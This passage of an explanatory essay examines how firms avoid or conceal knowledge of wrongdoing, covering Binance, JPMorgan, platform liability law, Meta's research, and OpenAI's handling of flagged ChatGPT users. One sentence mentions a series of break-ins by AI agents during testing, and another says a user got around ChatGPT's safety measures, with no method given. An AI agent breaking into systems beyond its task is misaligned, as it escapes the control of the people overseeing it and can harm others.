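Much of the rest was Binance concealing what it knew. From January 2020, its internal reports by country showed a large share of users in the United States. Late that year, a senior manager had the employee in charge of the database change the country code from "U.S." to "UNKWN" and restrict access to the information. The next report listed about the same share of users as unknown as had previously been listed as American. When an employee told the chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, that an American trading firm was using the exchange, he replied that someone should warn it not to connect from an American address, and added, "Don't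 leave anything in writing."

The compliance department worked the same way. Its head told colleagues that senior management's policy was never to report suspicious transactions. In 2019, after an outside contractor traced ransomware proceeds to accounts on the exchange, he told his staff to do nothing because the accounts belonged to a valuable client. He also wrote that "on the surface we cannot be seen to have US users" and proposed "creative means" to keep them.

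Binance's motive is clearer than TD Bank's. Its largest customers produced between two thirds and three quarters of its trading revenue in 2019, and in October 2020 a single American customer accounted for 12 percent of all its trading. Zhao wrote in a 2019 chat that Binance would not have become so big if it had blocked Americans from the start (quoted in *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks Announcing Binance and CEO Guilty*). Binance also feared the authorities, but mainly because they threatened this business. Zhao said the aim of moving the biggest American customers to foreign paperwork was to reduce Binance's losses while keeping American regulators from troubling it.

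Binance is therefore a poor example of pure ignorance. The anonymous accounts fit the definition best, since identity checks would have revealed customers whom Binance had to report or turn away. But the relabelled database shows that a firm can know a fact and then keep it from most of its staff. An AI company could do this by deleting the label that its classifier attached to a conversation.

Binance agreed to forfeit $2.5 billion and pay a $1.8 billion fine, according to The Record. It also had to search its past transactions and report the suspicious ones, which Garland expected to help investigations into cybercrime and terrorist fundraising. Such an order reduces what a firm gains by not looking, because the firm must eventually look anyway, if it still has the records. Zhao pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, which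 may lead other executives to discount the risk of punishment.

### JPMorgan and Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones, mainly through an account at JPMorgan Chase. Part of the bank did become suspicious. The bank's anti-money-laundering software generated alerts on the account in 2007 and 2008, and staff closed them without finding the fraud.

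A JPMorgan trading desk in London had invested the bank's own money in funds that placed it with Madoff. In the autumn of 2008, the desk examined his results and could not explain them. The bank withdrew most of its money, and in October it told the British authorities that his returns looked too good to be true. It filed no report in the United States, where it held Madoff's account. The London staff's suspicions did not reach the American employees responsible for reporting until after Madoff's arrest that December.

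In January 2014, JPMorgan agreed to forfeit $1.7 billion, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan deferred two criminal charges, one for an inadequate programme and one for failing to report. The OCC fined the bank another $350 million.

Of the three cases, this one offers the least proof of motive. The bank earned money from Madoff's account, but there is no public evidence that anyone kept the London analysis from the compliance staff to protect that income or out of fear of what a report would lead to. Cost does not explain it either, since the analysis was already done and forwarding it would have cost almost nothing. The bank also had a motive to use the information, and did use it to rescue its own investment. The most likely explanation is that the London desk's job was to manage the bank's losses, and no procedure required it to report doubts about a counterparty to the American compliance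 team.

The programme duty made that failure punishable without proof that anyone had planned it. Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, prosecutors would have had to persuade a court to combine what staff in London and New York knew. Knowledge could be divided in the same way at an AI company if its fraud team bans a customer for building phishing tools, but the safety team that decides what to report never hears about it.

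### When fines produce too many reports

These penalties give banks a reason to report, and a bank can protect itself most simply by reporting almost everything. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models this behavior. A bank judges how suspicious each customer transaction is, but the government cannot check whether that judgment is honest. It can only fine the bank if an unreported transaction later turns out to be money laundering. A larger fine therefore leads the bank to report transactions it considers less suspicious. If the fine is large enough, the bank reports every transaction, and its reports no longer help the government decide what to investigate.

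A simplified version shows the effect. A bank reports a transaction if

s × d × F > c

where s is the chance that the transaction is laundering, d is the chance that unreported laundering comes to light, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report. Suppose that a report costs $500 and that 10 percent of unreported laundering comes to light. The bank has 100 transactions with a 50 percent chance of being laundering, 10,000 with a 1 percent chance and a million with a 0.01 percent chance. The authority can investigate 1,000 reports and, because they all look alike, picks them at random.

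| Fine for each missed case | Lowest suspicion that the bank reports | Reports | Share that are laundering | Cases the authority finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $1 million | 0.5% | 10,100 | 1.5% | About 15 |
| $100 million | 0.005% | 1,010,100 | 0.02% | Fewer than one |

With each row, the bank reports more of the laundering and the authority finds less of it. Takáts still favors fines, because without them a bank would have no reason to monitor. He suggests lowering them or charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $9,500 would restore the 10 percent threshold at a fine of $1 million. But a fee also makes it more expensive to look for laundering, since a bank that never runs a monitoring scenario finds nothing to report and pays no fee.

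The table exaggerates the damage. Real reports describe what happened, and investigators can search them by name years later, so a report that looks useless when it arrives may still help. But Takáts found that American data were consistent with the model's general pattern. As enforcement became tougher, banks filed more reports and there were fewer money-laundering prosecutions. In 2005, FinCEN's director, William Fox, complained that banks were filing reports to avoid trouble with regulators, whether or not the conduct was suspicious, and that these "defensive filings" degraded the database. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their activity in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, and at the median bank law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of the reports. The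 institute wants lighter rules, and banks don't see most of the ways investigators use reports, so the 4 percent figure probably understates their value.

A fine for missed reports can lead a bank to report more of what it sees, as Takáts's model explains, or to monitor less and hope that nothing comes to light, as Arlen's explains. TD Bank seems to fit Arlen's model, since it cut its alerts in the years when other banks were complaining of too many reports. A separate penalty for inadequate monitoring is meant to stop banks from responding this way, which is why the programme duty matters more than the reporting duty for a firm tempted not to look.

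To reduce paperwork, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies issued guidance in October 2025 telling banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file a report. This should make alerts cheaper to review, and so weaken one of TD Bank's reasons for wanting fewer of them. But examiners may also find no record of why a bank did not file.

### What an AI deployer has in common with a bank

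An AI company's detection system works much like TD Bank's. Its classifier uses categories and thresholds, as the bank's software used scenarios, and people have to review the flags it produces, as they did the bank's alerts. The company decides how much activity the system examines and can change that without telling anyone. It can also repeat the bank's mistake with Zelle by letting its chatbot send emails and make purchases while still using a classifier built for conversation. It could then truthfully say that it monitors the new product.

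Banks can test whether an alert threshold is set too high by having analysts review a sample of transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert. If many of them deserved a report, the threshold is too high. TD Bank's compliance officer described this practice to a committee in 2018, after prosecutors had penalised another bank for abandoning it. By then TD Bank had effectively stopped too, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 monitoring scenarios. An AI company could use the same method by having reviewers read conversations that scored just below its threshold for violence, which would take far less work than reading everything.

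A bank needs a licence and has a supervisor that can send in examiners, forbid new branches or cap its assets. AI deployers generally have neither, and no general law requires them to monitor their users or report what they have reason to suspect. If the chatbot company were a bank, refusing to run the classifier could itself be an offence, and a customer could not sue it for making a report.

Banks must also keep most of these records for five years, so investigators could count the transactions TD Bank had not examined and work out how many alerts a switched-off scenario would have produced. They could do the same with an AI company only if it had kept the conversations.

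Suspicion is also harder to define in a conversation than in a bank transaction. Any teller can recognise a cash deposit of more than $10,000, but a user who describes a murder may be writing a novel. A reporting duty backed by heavy fines could therefore lead AI companies to file even larger numbers of useless reports than banks do, and each report would expose a private conversation.

Supervision did not make TD Bank check its monitoring for gaps, either. The OCC and FinCEN penalised it in 2013 for failing to report a Ponzi scheme, and the OCC criticised its technology again in 2018, yet the largest gap lasted until 2024, partly because examiners relied on what the bank told them. According to FinCEN, the bank's annual assessments wrongly recorded clearing-house payments as covered, because nobody had tested which transactions the software examined. An examiner of AI companies would have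 to run such tests, for instance by feeding known dangerous conversations into the monitoring system and counting how many it flags. The Zelle gap would have been easier to find, since anyone could have compared the scenarios' thresholds with the limit on transfers.

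## What online platforms did when knowledge created liability

Banks break the law if they fail to monitor. In the 1990s, American courts gave online services nearly the opposite incentive, because a service that checked what its users wrote could face more liability than one that didn't.

CompuServe sold subscribers access to news, databases and discussion forums. One forum carried *Rumorville*, a newsletter that attacked a rival newsletter, and the rival's owners sued CompuServe for defamation. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated the company as a distributor. A distributor is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of a defamatory statement, according to LexPlug's *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc*. CompuServe won because it had not looked at the newsletter. The court reasoned that CompuServe could no more examine every publication it carried than a library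 or a newsstand could, as quoted by the Digital Media Law Project. CompuServe had also hired another firm to run the forum, a job that included reviewing, deleting and editing its contents, according to the later Prodigy opinion, reproduced by Issues in Internet Law.

Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a family-oriented service. It published content guidelines, ran software that screened messages for offensive language, and had "board leaders" enforce the guidelines. In October 1994, an unidentified user posted messages on Prodigy accusing Stratton Oakmont, an investment bank, and its president of criminal fraud. The president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, but at the time the bank sued Prodigy. In May 1995 a New York trial judge, Stuart Ain, held that Prodigy's editorial control made it a publisher. Prodigy would have to answer for the postings as if it had written them,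 MediaLawLetter (1995) reported, though a trial would still decide whether they were false. Prodigy's screening missed many messages, the internet lawyer Martin Samson notes, so the ruling exposed it to lawsuits over everything it missed.

A commentary hosted by ibiblio played down the ruling because it depended on Prodigy's own stated policy and marketing and did not oblige other services to police their boards. That is true, but other services could also learn from the ruling that the way to stay safe was to make no promises about content and not check it. Ain considered this worry in his opinion, but thought that customers who wanted a controlled service would pay enough to cover the extra risk. They might if the control protected them, but the victims of defamation are often not customers.

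### How Section 230 removed the penalty

Congress took the worry more seriously and passed Section 230 in 1996, which bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of content someone else provided. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In their report, the lawmakers named the Prodigy ruling as one they meant to overturn.

Courts soon extended the immunity to services that knew about the content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number as the contact. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared, and angry strangers kept calling him. The Fourth Circuit held that AOL was immune even after his complaints. The court reasoned that if notice created liability, services would have a reason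 to stop investigating their own content, because investigating would give them notice more often.

In the formula from the earlier worked example, Section 230 sets both the compensation and the extra penalty for knowing to zero. Looking for harm therefore adds no liability for a platform, but the law gives it no reason to look. Judge Frank Easterbrook made this criticism in *Doe v. GTE* (2003), a case about websites that sold secretly filmed videos of college athletes undressing. He wrote that, on a broad reading of Section 230, a company that hosts such websites escapes liability whether or not it takes precautions. Because precautions cost money, he expected hosts to take none.

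Facebook and YouTube hired thousands of reviewers and built automated filters, mostly to find content for which American law would not have held them liable. They probably did so because of pressure from advertisers and users. That pressure is weaker when the victim is not a user and advertisers don't see the harmful content. AI companies that correct their models could also face a problem like Prodigy's, for the reasons Henderson and colleagues gave.

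### Copyright and trademark

Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property. For copyright, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives hosting services a safe harbour, which protects them from some penalties if they meet stated conditions. Among other things, a host must not know of infringing material or of facts that make infringement apparent, and it must quickly remove material once it knows or receives a proper notice. It does not have to monitor for infringement.

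Viacom sued YouTube over about 79,000 clips. It could easily show that YouTube's managers knew infringement was common, since surveys had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the videos people streamed contained copyrighted material. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit held that this general awareness was not enough to end YouTube's protection from liability. That required knowledge of particular clips, because a host cannot remove a clip it has not identified. The court added that willful blindness to a particular infringement can count as knowledge of it. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013 because Viacom could not show which clips YouTube had known about or deliberately avoided identifying.

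In September 2005, YouTube had a link that let users flag a video as copyrighted. Chad Hurley, one of the founders, asked his colleagues to remove it, in an email that Viacom submitted as evidence in its lawsuit against YouTube. He reasoned that YouTube could be liable if it left flagged videos up, but without the link, copyright owners would have to find the videos and send notices themselves. YouTube was turning down free information because of its legal consequences, which is strategic ignorance by the free-scan test.

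YouTube did have a reasonable argument against relying on users' flags, because users often cannot tell whether a copyright owner has approved a clip. YouTube said that Viacom's own marketers had secretly uploaded some of Viacom's programmes. But Hurley gave a different reason in his email. YouTube's position changed when checking for copyrighted clips began to bring in money. In 2007, it introduced the system now called Content ID, which compares uploads with files from copyright owners and lets them block a match or earn advertising money from it. Viacom sued in the same year, so fear of liability may also have played a part.

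Reviewing content can still put a host's safe harbour at risk. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), moderators screened submissions to a celebrity gossip community and published about a third of them. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the moderators were acting as LiveJournal's agents. If they were, the company could lose its protection because of their choices and be treated as knowing what they knew, two risks it would not have faced without moderators.

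In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the Second Circuit adopted a similar rule for trademarks. Tiffany had bought samples of supposed Tiffany jewellery on eBay and judged about three quarters of them counterfeit, though the trial judge found flaws in its method. The court held that eBay could be liable for continuing to serve sellers only if it knew which particular listings were infringing. It also warned that a service with reason to suspect infringement may not deliberately avoid learning of particular sales. eBay had not done this. It removed the listings that Tiffany reported and spent up to $20 million a year on measures against fraud, including software that searched for suspicious listings. Searching for infringement helped eBay's defence by making an accusation of willful blindness hard to sustain.

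### Europe's protection for voluntary searching

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) still makes a host's liability depend on what it knows, but tries to reduce the legal risk of looking for illegal content. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about, or that it removes quickly once it does. In a claim for damages, it can also lose this protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Under Article 7, a host does not lose protection solely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, provided that it does so diligently and in good faith. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor.

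Article 7 therefore protects the decision to search, but not a failure to act on what the search finds. Suppose a platform scans a million posts, its software flags 1,000, and its reviewers read 600 of them. If the platform leaves up a post that a reviewer recognised as illegal, it does so knowingly. The Act does not say whether a flag that no person has read amounts to knowledge, so the platform faces uncertainty about the other 400 that it would have avoided by not scanning.

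| Rule | What can make the service liable | Effect of searching voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| *Cubby* | Knowing, or having reason to know, of the defamation | Findings create liability |
| *Prodigy* | Exercising editorial control | The service answers for everything, including what it misses |
| Section 230 | Almost nothing, for content that others provide | Little legal effect |
| US copyright safe harbour | Leaving up a clip it knows, or should see from known facts, is infringing | Findings count as knowledge |
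| *Tiffany* | Continuing to serve a seller it knows or has reason to know is infringing | Findings count, but searching helps to rebut willful blindness |
| Digital Services Act | Leaving up content it knows is illegal | Searching is safe, but findings count as knowledge |

The Act also lets outsiders give a host knowledge it might prefer not to have. Article 16 requires hosts to provide an easy way to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a diligent host to recognise the illegality without detailed legal study. A host that did what Hurley proposed would struggle to comply with this article. The largest platforms must also assess the risks of their services every year, whatever they already know.

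### How platforms responded when the rules changed

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in 2018, is a useful test because complaints triggered its duties. Large social networks had to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and faced fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. In the first six months, YouTube and Twitter each reported complaints about more than 200,000 items, while Facebook reported complaints about roughly 1,700. In 2019, the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete count of complaints and said the company had made its complaint form too hard to find.

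Facebook users had a separate, more visible button for reporting breaches of the company's own rules. So Facebook may have seen much of the same content as its competitors while receiving far fewer of the complaints that triggered duties under German law. No email like Hurley's shows that Facebook intended this, and a company might sincerely prefer to apply one set of rules worldwide.

The Act seems to have had some effect on what people could read. Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko (2021) compared Twitter users in Germany and Austria and found that hate speech in German tweets about migration became less common and less intense. Twitter may have removed more of it, or users may have become more careful.

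In 2018, the United States removed part of websites' Section 230 immunity in sex trafficking cases and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. Craigslist responded by closing its personal advertisements, saying that it could not risk its other services. This eliminated the risk without Craigslist having to find out which advertisements were dangerous. The Government Accountability Office reported that federal prosecutors had used the new offence only once by March 2021, and that parts of the market had moved to websites abroad.

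Rules based on notices can also lead platforms to remove lawful material, because a host that removes whatever people report keeps its safe harbour without having to judge the requests. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield sampled from more than 108 million copyright removal requests, most of them sent to Google, for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). In about 4 percent of the sampled requests, the material did not match the work that the sender claimed to own, and nearly 30 percent were questionable in some way.

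None of this research measures whether platforms searched less when knowledge exposed them to greater liability. Outsiders can count complaints and removals, but they can rarely see how much a platform monitors. The best evidence about motive comes from internal documents disclosed in lawsuits, and the largest collection is from Meta.

### Meta's research on its own products

Most of these rules concern content that users post. Meta's researchers instead studied how the company's own products affected people, and the results could help prove that Meta had designed those products badly or lied about them.

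In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week. According to a filing by American school districts, unsealed in November 2025, participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the findings as a product of negative media coverage. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed.

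One weakness of the study was that participants knew they had left Facebook, so those who expected to feel better may have said that they did. But outside economists had already run a larger experiment of this kind, paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and found a small improvement in well-being. A flawed first study of a plausible harm is normally a reason to run a better one, so whether Meta planned a replacement would help show whether it ended the work because of the method alone.

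The clearest evidence of motive dates from September 2021, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published leaked Meta research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether the company should stop researching mental health harms to its users, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026). He said Apple did not seem to study such things (9to5Mac, *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*). The managers' options included outsourcing sensitive studies, disbanding some teams and centralising access to the results, and they favoured centralising (Particle.news, *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research*). Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

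These emails come close to a real free-scan test. In September 2021, the research was no more expensive or less informative than before, but it could do more damage to Meta if it became public, and Zuckerberg responded by asking whether to do less of it. Meta did not stop the research, however. Centralising access keeps a company's leaders informed while allowing fewer employees to see or leak the findings.

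Lawyers came into the picture more directly in four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of federal lawsuits about teenagers' mental health. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes them as messages in which Meta's researchers relayed legal advice:

- Two documents concerned advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them.
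- Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits.
- The fourth dealt with a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which the researchers had planned to give to Meta's executives.

Removing a passage from finished research conceals something the company already knows. Blocking a study is strategic ignorance in the strict sense, and so is withholding a finding from executives if the aim is to keep them from knowing it.

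In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents and said that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes vetoed research on young users of virtual reality. Improve the News' *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research* summarises critics' claims that Meta ordered researchers to delete evidence of adults sexually propositioning children and stopped collecting data that showed children under 10 using its virtual worlds. Meta called the account a false narrative built from selected examples. It said that its virtual reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022, and that privacy rules require it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

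Both sides could be right about the deletion. American privacy law restricts what Meta may keep about a child, but a researcher could delete the child's name and voice and still record that a child had described being propositioned. The number of approved studies also gives little indication of which ones the lawyers turned down, so a list of rejected proposals, with reasons, would be more informative.

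Under the law on children's data, a service not directed at children has to get parents' consent only if it actually knows it is collecting a child's data, which gives companies a reason not to check users' ages too closely. Meta did check to some extent. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Meta suspended Facebook users who tried to change their birth date to one that made them younger than 13, had people review reports of underage users, and linked accounts that seemed to belong to the same child. The judge left the question of whether the law applied to Meta for trial.

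### What the courts and the settlement decided

Meta tried to keep the four documents out of the District of Columbia's lawsuit by claiming attorney-client privilege. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams rejected the claim because the privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but expressly did not decide whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

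In January 2026, two California courts both reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, describes both rulings. The federal court found no sign that Meta had destroyed the original research, because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both existed. The state court held that lawyers may confidentially advise on the direction of future research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

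In May, a federal magistrate judge likewise protected messages in which Meta's lawyers had urged an employee to alter a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn Williams's ruling. It held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), so the disagreement remains.

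The California approach protects existing evidence but does little to stop a company from deciding never to create it. Under the state court's ruling, plaintiffs may tell a jury which research Meta pursued and what it left unpublished, but they may not use the legal advice that led to those choices. That advice is often the best evidence of whether a company avoided a study because it feared the result or for some innocent reason.

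The Chamber and NetChoice have a serious counterargument. Companies need candid advice to obey the law, and a lawyer may properly tell an employee not to present a personal guess as the company's conclusion. Their brief cites a guide for corporate lawyers, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, as an example of ordinary practice. If such advice is routine, piercing the privilege in every case would be disruptive, but lawyers are also regularly warning many companies about the dangers of writing things down.

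Juries have reached verdicts on Meta's conduct, but not on this question. In New Mexico, jurors watched recorded testimony in which Zuckerberg played down many of his researchers' documents, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*. In March 2026, they found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit over addictive design.

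The states' federal trial began on August 18, 2026, and ended in a settlement the following week. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta announced that, subject to the court's approval, teenagers in those places will have a default limit of two hours a day, and most of the terms will last ten years. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, News From The States reports, and the settlement left thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts unresolved, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). The settlement therefore did not establish whether Meta's lawyers had suppressed research.

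Other companies could easily conclude from the case that Meta's mistake was to do the research. The states' deception claims contrasted Meta's public denials that its products were addictive with internal documents that called them addictive. Meta argued in its defence, among other things, that the science was uncertain and that nobody could show the people who made the denials knew otherwise. That defence works better for a company that has never studied the question. One Meta employee wrote that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, "doesn't want to hear it", referring to a presentation on how the app affects teenagers.

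But avoiding the research would not have protected Meta from all of the states' claims, because some attacked the design of the products themselves. The research was also commercially useful. A 2023 Instagram presentation found that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app, so a company that stopped studying compulsive use would know less about why it was losing users. Meta could have kept the research and reduced its exposure to the deception claims by making public statements that matched its researchers' findings. AI companies now face a similar choice. In lawsuits filed in October 2026, eight states also accused OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

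## What AI companies detected, missed and did about it

Unlike the chatbot company in the earlier example, which never ran its classifier, OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for signs of violence. In June 2025, its software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI closed it without telling the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself.

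This case provides some of the best public evidence of what AI companies do with signs of risk, as do the suicide of Adam Raine and a series of break-ins by AI agents during testing. Much of the detail comes from lawsuits and from the companies themselves, and everyone involved has an interest in promoting their own version.

### The account that OpenAI banned

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company had handled the account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, but they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral to the police.

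OpenAI has since loosened that requirement. O'Leary explained that a user may be close to committing violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

A rule that requires a target and a date before referral will miss attackers who don't reveal those details, but a looser rule sends the police to people who were writing fiction or venting. O'Leary gives no figures for how many accounts OpenAI reviewed or referred under either rule, so outsiders can't judge from her letter whether the old one was a reasonable compromise.

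She says OpenAI worked on the new criteria several months before her letter of February 26. It may therefore have had them before the attack, when it could still have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. She doesn't mention any review of those accounts. A review would have taken little work compared with scanning conversations, because the software had already found the accounts and staff had already read them. If this was a lapse, it looks more like inattention than avoidance, since a company trying to escape a duty to report would be unlikely to loosen its own criteria.

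OpenAI also had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then told the police. O'Leary does not say whether OpenAI had other information that could have linked the two accounts earlier.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. A week later, families of seven victims sued, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September, and Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that the province did too.

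The families allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that management overruled them. In the September complaints, the plaintiffs add that the decision came from the team in charge of public relations, led by Chris Lehane. They make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not claim first-hand knowledge. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said that public relations played no part. The quoted denial does not address whether the investigators wanted to call the police.

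If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI behaved like the head teller in the *Bank of New England* case, who knew a report was due and chose not to file it. It is unclear, though, whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report. If Kwon is right, OpenAI's staff applied a rule that turned out to be too strict. Neither version is strategic ignorance in the strict sense, because OpenAI scanned the conversations and people read what the scan found.

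### What other companies could learn from the lawsuits

Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September to dismiss the cases. Its main argument on reporting became public in December. OpenAI says it does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

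California's Supreme Court created that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). It covered therapists who should have recognised a danger, as well as those who did. The state legislature later limited liability to cases in which the patient had actually communicated to the therapist a serious threat against an identifiable victim, so constructive knowledge is no longer enough.

In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument would be less convincing if OpenAI's staff had read the user's conversations and banned the account.

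The lesson other companies draw from Tumbler Ridge will depend on the rule the courts adopt. The table shows how three possible rules would apply to a claim that a company should have warned the police.

| Rule the court adopts | Company that flagged the user and kept quiet | Company that never scanned |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to warn | Not liable | Not liable |
| A duty to warn once staff know of a threat | May be liable | Not liable |
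| A duty to take reasonable care to find and report threats | May be liable if its review was careless | May be liable for not scanning |

If the duty begins only when a company knows about a risk, a rival has a reason to scan less. It could also let software close accounts automatically, so that no employee reads the conversations. Or it could refer every account that looks suspicious to the police, as banks do with transactions, which would protect the company but harm many innocent users.

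The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding the shooter and of selling a defective product. A company that never scanned could also face the product claim, because that claim concerns how the chatbot answered.

Publicity gives companies another reason to avoid knowing about risks, because any company that keeps conversations now has to consider that the public may one day read them. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the account and that employees had debated whether to call the police, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. In December, a federal judge, Jacqueline Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT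 records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI had cited privacy, the police investigation and a federal law that restricts the disclosure of users' communications.

The same records also contain evidence in OpenAI's favor. Bot Mutiny reports that the company counted over 1,800 occasions on which ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests and more than 500 on which it suggested professional help. OpenAI also says that she complained about a newer version of ChatGPT and then used it over 90 percent less, and cites this as evidence that its updates had not made violent material easier to get. But over 1,800 refusals to one person are a risk signal, and a company can count refusals per user with little effort. If many of them came from the second account, such a count might have drawn attention to that account months before the attack.

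After the shooting, O'Leary committed OpenAI to better detection of returning users, regular checks of the thresholds its software uses and a direct line to the Canadian police. But she made these promises two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers and before the families sued. A smaller company that no minister has questioned may decide against closer monitoring, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

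Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. Such a law could have settled the argument over Tumbler Ridge, where staff had already read the conversations. On its own, it would give a company without a classifier another reason not to build one. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that lawsuits are a good way to regulate chatbots, because it is often unclear what causes someone to commit an atrocity. He also fears that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

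### Flags in the Raine case

As part of their case against OpenAI, Adam Raine's parents allege that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company took no action in response. By their account, the software was more than 50 percent confident about 181 of the messages and more than 90 percent confident about 23. They say the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025, when he died.

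The parents use these numbers to argue that OpenAI could see their son's crisis developing. A tenfold increase in messages about suicide over four months is much less ambiguous than a single message may be. Even if OpenAI had sent staff only the messages its software flagged with more than 90 percent confidence, they would have received 23 from this one user.

OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It points to the crisis resources that ChatGPT offered him and says that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product. It also says that he got around its safety measures, and that its terms forbid both this and use by minors without a parent's consent. These arguments concern responsibility for the death and do not explain why so many flags led to no human review, if the parents are right that none took place.

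The free-scan test is hard to apply here because OpenAI had already run the scan but had nobody reading the results. In August 2025, the month the Raines sued, OpenAI said that, out of respect for users' privacy, it did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement. Privacy is a plausible innocent reason for not involving the police, but a weaker one for not having its own staff look, since OpenAI already used human reviewers for threats against other people. A month later, it introduced parental controls under which trained staff review signs of acute distress in a teenager's account and can alert the parents, so it had evidently been able to provide reviewers for at least some of the flags.

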